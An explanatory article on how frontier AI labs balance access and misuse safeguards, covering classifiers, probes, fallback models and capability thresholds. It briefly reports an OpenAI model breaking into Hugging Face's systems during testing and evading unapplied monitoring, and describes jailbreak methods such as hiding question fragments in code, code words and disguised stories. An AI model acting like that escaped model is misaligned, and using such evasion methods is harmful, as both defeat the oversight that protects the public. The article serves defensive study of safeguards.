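# How AI labs balance broad access and misuse safeguards when they release frontier models

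## What does a lab decide when it releases a frontier model?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, called labs, train them and offer access through chat applications and programming interfaces. The abilities that make these models useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen. Labs therefore use safeguards, which are measures that make misuse harder, less harmful or easier to detect.

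In June 2026 Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, released one model under two names on the same day. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. Anthropic described the two as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for the second group. A Fable user who asks for help with hacking gets an answer from an older, weaker model, while a Mythos user gets the full model's answer. Anthropic thus released the full model for some users and topics and held it back for others.

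### The choices in a release

A lab's most visible choice is who gets access to the model. It can open the model to anyone with an account, limit it to named partners, or do both at once with different settings. It can also change one setting without changing the others. Anthropic, for example, planned a program for biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but leave the cybersecurity ones in place. OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work, a restriction it had explained beforehand in *Path to Astra* (2026).

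A lab also decides which topics to restrict and how broadly to restrict each one. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic's earlier models blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but Fable 5 launched with a block on most requests related to biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it widened the block because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

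The simplest way to handle a restricted request is to refuse it. Fable 5 instead hands the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user sees a notice of the switch. This is kinder to an honest user than a refusal, though it helps less if the task needed the stronger model. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks might slow, pause or stop their work. When a monitor flags the model for possibly overstepping its instructions, a user of ChatGPT or of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may have to review the action before the task continues. If the task is running through the programming interface, it stops.

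Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records help the company find attacks spread over many requests, each of which may look innocent alone, and harmless requests that it blocked by mistake.

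The last consideration is how quickly a lab can change any of these decisions. Both companies launched with stricter settings than they wanted. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", and Anthropic called its own safeguards stricter than ideal and promised to narrow them. Strict settings inconvenience users much less if the lab relaxes them within weeks than if they stay for a year, so it is worth checking whether the lab kept such a promise. A lab can also restrict access further after release. Anthropic at one point suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it.

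A lab's control over a released model depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the lab or a cloud partner controls. Users send text and get text back, but they never hold the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Because every request goes through those computers, the lab can check it, keep a copy, change a setting for everybody at once or close an account. A lab that publishes its weights gives up this control, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the checks. Even with a hosted model, the lab cannot recall an answer it has already given, and it sees the conversation but not the laboratory or network where the user applies the answer. It also loses control if someone steals the weights, which is why the labs' safety policies pair safeguards against misuse with requirements for computer security.

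### Why the words of a request are not enough

Labs worry about uplift, the help that a model gives a malicious user beyond what other available tools give, rather than about every answer a criminal might find useful. A model's uplift depends on which tools it is compared with. Anthropic mentioned internet search engines when it announced Fable 5. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and one of Anthropic's thresholds uses the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed, old baseline, a lab cannot declare a new model harmless merely because last year's models already gave the same help.

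Much of this help is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Suppose a user pastes in part of a web browser's code and asks the model to find a flaw and write a file that triggers it. The browser's developers need such a file to prove the flaw is real and to test their fix. An intruder needs the same file to get in, and nothing in the file shows which purpose it was written for. In a safety test, OpenAI's experts had Astra do this kind of work on a hardened browser, and the model built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened an HTML file. In another test, Astra used two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, and OpenAI then began reporting them to the code's maintainers.

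Biology has the same difficulty. Adeno-associated viruses are small viruses used to carry gene therapies into a patient's cells. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The models beat specialized protein models without being trained specifically for the task. A researcher who asks for such a prediction may want to improve a therapy, but Anthropic was concerned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Both people might ask the same question.

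A classifier is an automated system, separate from the main model, that judges whether a request or answer falls in a restricted category. Flagging a harmless request is a false positive, and missing a harmful one is a false negative. Setting the same classifier to flag more content reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Labs can partly avoid this tradeoff by using information beyond the text itself. OpenAI, for instance, makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it has assessed as higher risk, though it can also misjudge accounts.

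Some users also try to get past safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Its stated goal is to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Even a lab with strict blocking therefore relies on monitoring how people use the model after release.

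### When a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards

The large labs have written policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The lab tests each new model, compares the results with the thresholds, and decides which safeguards must be in place before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both set a lower and a higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI does the same for cybersecurity.

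| Lab and field | Lower threshold | What follows | Higher threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Classifiers, access controls, testing for jailbreaks, security controls | The model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
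| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Strong safeguards before outside release; security controls | "Critical": the model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the full production cycle without people | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | "High": the model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | As for biology, plus safeguards against a misbehaving model in large-scale internal use | "Critical": the model finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal alone | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

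Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025, takes a similar approach. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets them for areas including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before it launches a model that has reached one of these levels, it reviews a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

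No test measures these abilities exactly. A skilled user may get better results from a model than the testers did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule that out. The *Frontier Governance Framework* counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

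Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026; the policy's web page, last updated on December 2, still lists it as the newest (Anthropic, 2026). Its thresholds constrain the company less than they once did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the more demanding recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That may be right, but the change leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to. It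 matters less for misuse than for other risks, since Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons.

The thresholds do not explain every release decision. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. It has none for cyberattacks, although cybersecurity was the main reason for keeping Mythos 5 from the public. Anthropic can also pause when the policy does not require it. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

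Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would revise the framework because Astra looked likely to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. No successor to version 2 seems to have appeared by early December, so it remains the version to consult.

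The Critical threshold delayed Astra's release and changed its terms, but OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. Version 2 calls for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might be at that level. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards, and it released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

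### What each setting costs

Blocking misuse also keeps some honest users from doing their work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would keep some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses, at a time when AI-fueled attacks were growing. OpenAI also warned that its checks might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. But broad access gives more attackers a chance to look for a jailbreak. If a lab blocks less and monitors more, customers lose some privacy, because someone has to keep and sometimes read what they wrote.

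Monitoring can replace some blocking, but only if the lab sees the misuse and acts in time. The Hugging Face incident did not involve a malicious customer, but it shows how a lab can miss harmful activity. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had monitoring but did not apply it to the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated that model. OpenAI has since built a system for its internal training and testing that checks a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and estimates that the system needs roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

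Whether half an hour is fast enough depends on the misuse. An intrusion into a company's network can take days, and a lab that notices early can close the account before the worst damage. A person who needs one missing step for a weapon can copy the answer and leave within a minute. The case for blocking is therefore strongest when a single answer could do great harm, while monitoring can do more when an attacker has to keep coming back. A lab that stores no conversations has to catch both kinds of misuse while the user is still connected.

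## How do safeguards act on a request?

The earlier request for a file that triggers a flaw in a web browser could come from a developer or an intruder. On a hosted model, that request can fail at several points. The model itself may decline because the lab trained it to refuse such requests. A classifier may block the request before the model starts writing, or cut the answer off partway. The user then gets a refusal, an error or an answer from a weaker model.

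### What the model declines by itself

In refusal training, a developer shows a model which requests to answer and which to decline, and rewards it for telling them apart. This needs no second system, so it adds little to the developer's cost for each answer. It works best on openly malicious requests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, to refuse requests such as those for help stealing credentials. The browser request mentions no victim, so a model trained this way may well answer it.

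A refusal-trained model is also very sensitive to wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two prompts asking for the same technical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the first, which read like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which sounded slightly more like a plan.

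OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, using a method it calls safe completions. Graders score an answer by what it would enable rather than by what the user seems to intend. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without actionable detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, it then tries out answers and is trained towards those with a higher reward, *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1.

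Because the formula multiplies the two scores, an answer that clearly breaks the rules scores zero, however useful it is. A refusal is safe but scores low because it is unhelpful. The model scores highest when it gives as much help as the rules allow. For the browser request, it might explain what kind of error the code contains and how to fix it, but leave out the file that triggers the error. That would be enough for a developer who only wants to fix the bug, but not for one who needs the file to prove that the bug is real.

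Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in this part of the training. Safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on other prompts about the same. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity, which OpenAI's researchers think involved less serious harm. They also compared GPT-5 with o3. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

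GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The gains in helpfulness need more careful interpretation because an AI grader scored answers from 1 to 4 and gave flat refusals the lowest score. A model that explains its refusals was therefore bound to do better on malicious prompts, where the gain was more than a full point. The human comparison is more convincing. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the other answer more helpful in 30%, and the two tied in the rest. All these prompts came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, so we can learn little from the results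 about people who keep trying until the model gives in.

Some later research keeps the refusal but improves its content. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers refusals towards explanation and constructive alternatives without changing when a model refuses.

### Training a classifier from written rules

A determined attacker can get past a model's own training fairly easily. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried a large set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons on a Claude model with no other protection, and 86% worked. To counter this, the Anthropic team added separate classifiers, one to check the prompt and one to check the answer.

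A classifier of this kind starts from a constitution, which is a list of permitted and restricted content in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. It restricts help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals, or with scaling up their production. Without the list of permitted content, the classifier flags far too much harmless chemistry.

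Anthropic then uses a language model without safety training to write requests and answers for every category in the constitution. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks. The researchers add harmless material from contractors and train a smaller Claude model on the whole collection to serve as the classifier. Finally, they measure how often it flags ordinary conversations and how many attacks using tricks absent from the training data it misses.

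The classifier for answers runs while the main model is still writing. After each token it estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer once that estimate passes a set level. The user can therefore start reading at once instead of waiting for a check of the complete text. Because a stopped answer cannot resume, the later stages of training score the classifier on its highest estimate so far. This penalizes even one confident false alarm early in a harmless answer, since in use it would cut the answer off.

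Anthropic can change what a classifier blocks by editing the constitution and repeating the process. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company did this for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. Anthropic rewrote the rules to exempt more harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, made new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still flagged harmful and dual-use research. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic started with a set of harmful exchanges and added variations and automated attacks. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because large-scale abuse depends on such tasks.

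### How well the first version worked

Sharma and colleagues published two main results in January 2025, each from a different system. The first came from a deliberately strict prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and the researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it useless as a product.

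One reported attempt seemed to succeed at first because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. A lab therefore has to test the software around a classifier as well as the classifier itself.

The second result came from a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. When the paper came out, paid attackers had not spent thousands of hours trying to break this version. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to break the first-generation system, had turned up one universal jailbreak.

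### Checking the prompt and the answer together

In the first design, one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer, but neither considered the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways to exploit this weakness. An attacker could scatter fragments of a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and tell the model to reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to anyone who had not read the prompt.

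Such tricks make the model less useful to the attacker, because a model that has to write in riddles or broken-up text reasons less well. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one jailbreak and to 49% with another. The difference between the two is worrying because an attacker who keeps looking may find a jailbreak that lowers accuracy even less.

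The Anthropic researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer in light of the prompt. It was harder to get past but needed 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce the computing needed, they put a smaller classifier in front of it that checks everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. The smaller classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses only a little extra computing and the user never notices it.

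They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, which needs even less computation. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to work out the next token. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Since the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

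A probe that scores every token can easily score a single odd word wrongly, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time during training. They also designed the training to let the probe rate the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless and raise its score only when the harmful part arrived.

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

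Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack each version and counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
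| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic, the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version.

Refusals fell less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The reported 87% drop compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% rate from 2025. In the researchers' side-by-side comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it, but it needs much less compute.

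The security result is encouraging but rests on few cases. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the old design's rate. The comparison is also inexact because the systems protected different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and the bounty along the way. No tester found a universal jailbreak against the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty program did find some against the previous version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

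These figures all cover weapons topics, which ordinary users seldom ask about. Cybersecurity is harder to safeguard because harmful requests look much like those that programmers and security staff make in their everyday work.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) took on this harder problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The probes read only the prompt, not the model's answer.

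Long prompts caused the most trouble. A programmer may send the model several whole code repositories at once, and an attacker can hide one harmful sentence among them. A simple probe averages its scores over the entire prompt, so one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. Training directly on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, so the researchers changed how the probe calculates its score. Their preferred probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the score for the whole prompt.

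The table compares that probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers instructed to act as a classifier.

| Type of error | Averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks missed in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
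| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed when spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly written disguised attacks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The second row is closest to the browser request. It covers harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to review code for weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about one in seven of them, twice as many as the probe did, so a bigger and more expensive classifier does not always flag fewer harmless requests.

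The last two rows are relevant to Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than what happens inside it. Google DeepMind's probe caught more known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but when another model rewrote the attacks as innocent-looking stories, the probe missed twice as many as Flash. Anthropic's probe monitors the answer as well as the prompt, which may make it harder to fool, but Google DeepMind's results are a reason not to rely on a probe alone.

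Like Anthropic's researchers, Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining methods. Their system clears prompts with a very low probe score, flags those with a very high one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only about 8% of prompts needed Flash, and the system made fewer errors overall than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Google has since added probes against cyber misuse to the public version of Gemini.

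OpenAI has also checked conversations in stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first classifier detects only whether a conversation touches on a sensitive subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then checks those that do. Anthropic's first stage is instead meant to detect attempted misuse.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

Fable 5 uses a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a trained classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the check also covers files, web search results and stored memories, so a document the user didn't write can cause a block.

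If the system blocks the browser request, Claude's apps rerun it on Claude Opus 4.8 unless the user has turned this off. Companies that build their own software on Claude have to set up this fallback themselves. Otherwise, their program receives a response marked as a refusal, usually with the category that caused it. The fallback applies only when a classifier blocks a request, not when Fable 5 itself declines because of its training.

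Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers, describes how the user's experience depends on when the block comes. If the block comes before Fable 5 has written anything, the user waits for the failed attempt as well as the new one. If it comes while an answer is appearing on the user's screen, Opus 4.8 continues from the text already there. Later messages in the same conversation go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again. In Claude's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so a single false positive can leave someone working with that model for a whole afternoon.

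Getting an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 is a smaller loss than a refusal, since Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best public model until Fable 5 appeared. The harm from a false positive is then only the difference between the two models, which makes it easier for a lab to set its classifiers cautiously.

But the attacker gets the same answer as the developer. A fallback protects people only if the second model is less dangerous in the relevant field or has its own safeguards that stop the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 allows a fairly direct check, because one of its tests, ExploitBench, resembles the browser request. The test gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how many of 16 steps towards a full attack the model completes. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards,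 completed 10.75 steps on average. Opus 4.8 completed 5.56, which makes it clearly weaker but by no means harmless.

With the safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at this test. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion is reasonable for users who ask openly, but it depends on the classifiers flagging attempts early enough. On average, they flagged an attempt after 27 of a possible 300 turns, and Fable 5, the stronger model, worked on the task until then.

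The fallback model depends on the subject and changes as new models appear. Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which it considers less capable in biology than Fable 5, while requests about offensive hacking still go to the older Opus 4.8. If someone tries to make Fable reveal its internal reasoning, the system blocks the request and offers no fallback. Anthropic uses its prices to discourage people from repeatedly testing the limits. It charges for blocked biology requests even when the user gets no output, but not for blocked cybersecurity requests, because false positives are more common in cybersecurity.

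OpenAI had used a similar design four months before Fable 5. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Automated monitors checked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a general model with weaker hacking skills. At first these checks applied to whole accounts, so a programmer whose work looked suspicious could lose access to the newer model for unrelated tasks too. To get it back, the programmer had to join OpenAI's program for verified users. OpenAI said it planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases.

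OpenAI is stricter with companies that use its most cyber-capable models through the API. *Cybersecurity checks* describes no fallback for them. If suspicious activity passes a certain level, OpenAI can cut off a company's access for up to seven days, during which its requests return an error. For customers whose conversations it does not store, OpenAI also checks each request separately and may stop an answer midway. If a company labels its requests by user, it can usually limit the loss of access to one person, after a warning and a human review; otherwise, everyone who works there may lose access.

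## How sensitive should a safety classifier be?

A classifier scores each exchange, and the lab blocks those that score above a cutoff it chooses. Suppose a classifier rates the browser request at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer and the intruder both get the file if the cutoff is 0.5, and neither gets it if the cutoff is 0.3.

Anthropic has set cutoffs by deciding how many false positives it can accept, then catching as much misuse as that limit allows. For the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of cutoffs, one for prompts and one for answers, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within several limits. One limit capped extra refusals at half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues later set their cutoffs to refuse 0.1% of the same collection.

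### Moving the cutoff, improving the classifier or changing the rules

If a lab plots the share of harmful requests its classifier catches against the share of harmless ones it flags at every possible cutoff, the points form a curve. Changing the cutoff only moves the lab along that curve, reducing one kind of error while increasing the other. A better classifier has a higher curve, so the lab can catch more misuse and block fewer honest users at the same time.

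A classifier can block more harmful requests than another and still be worse at telling them apart from benign ones. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening the biological designs of AI agents, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to work on 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of benign ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. If Opus 4.8 had also refused a random third of the sequences it accepted, it would have refused about as many benign sequences as Sonnet 5 and about 84% of the toxins. Sonnet 5's extra refusals therefore caught no more toxins than random refusals would have.

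Anthropic's strict 2025 prototype had a similar problem, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues trained a second system on the same rules with better methods. It refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of the attacks collected against the prototype succeeded against it. The comparison is biased in the second system's favor because the testers had not designed their attacks to beat it, but a change of cutoff alone cannot explain such a large drop in refusals.

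A lab can also change what counts as restricted. If it decides that anyone may ask a model to find flaws in source code, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, those requests no longer count as misuse, and the classifier blocks fewer requests even if it is no better at telling them apart. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that labs should not set rules by topic alone, but should judge each request on several dimensions of how it might help attackers and defenders. Measuring the classifier can't settle whether to make such a change, because the decision depends on how much risk is acceptable.

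### Why most blocks affect harmless users

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless sessions. In a hypothetical example, a lab handles 10 million sessions, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 95 of the harmful sessions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100,000, so only about one flagged session in 1,050 is harmful. If the lab cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% without missing more misuse, about one in 106 is harmful.

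These flags are still informative. A random session in the example has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, and a session flagged at the 1% rate is about 95 times more likely to be harmful. Whether this is enough to justify a block depends on how much harm the block would do and how much it would prevent.

An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. At the 0.1% rate, the classifier flags about 10,000 harmless sessions. If all of them came from 100,000 sessions about computer security, one in ten of those sessions would be blocked, while users working on other topics would be unaffected.

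When Fable 5 came out, its safety classifiers blocked harmless biology questions. The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test with 120 harmless exam questions. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With so few questions, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be chance, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. For Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model, though the same question worked soon afterwards.

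### A rule for when to block

A lab can weigh the two kinds of error with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *q* the harm a block does to a harmless user, *H* the harm if the strong model helps a malicious user, and *h* the harm if the fallback model does.

If the strong model answers, the expected harm is *pH*. If the lab blocks, the expected cost to harmless users is (1 − *p*)*q*, and the fallback adds an expected harm of *ph*. Blocking is better when

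(1 − *p*)*q* + *ph* < *pH*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *q* / (*q* + *H* − *h*).

The values in this table are invented and show only how the answer moves.

| What follows a block | *q* | *H* | *h* | Block if the chance of harm exceeds about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Fallback to a much weaker model | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 900,000 |
| Fallback to an almost equally dangerous model | 1 | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
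| Fallback to a much weaker model, with harms 100 times smaller | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 9,000 |

With these numbers, the smaller loss from each false positive justifies blocking more requests as long as the fallback model can do less than 90% of the harm that the strong model can. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 completed about half as many steps towards an attack as Mythos 5, which would put it well below that threshold if steps were a fair measure of harm.

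The second row implies that the lab should send a request to the strong model only if the classifier rates it as much safer than average. In the invented example above, the average session has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, which is nine times the level at which the fallback should take over. Anthropic describes a similar approach for Fable 5.

A fallback still gives a malicious user some help, so a refusal is sometimes better. With the numbers in the first two rows, a refusal is better once the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 11,000. A lab could use the fallback for mildly suspicious requests and refuse the worst ones.

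Under the rule, a lab compares blocking a request with letting the strong model answer it, but the lab may also have to choose between blocking broadly and releasing later. Anthropic said it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. A biologist who gets the fallback is little worse off than during a delay, and other users get the new model immediately. This is a sound reason not to wait, though it does not prove that the block had to be quite so broad.

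### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to find it frustrating.

Anthropic has published a list of which cybersecurity uses it aims to block or allow. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits. It aims to allow benign work, such as debugging and analyzing logs. Low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other models can already find, falls in between. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them, which accounts for most of the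 safety margin.

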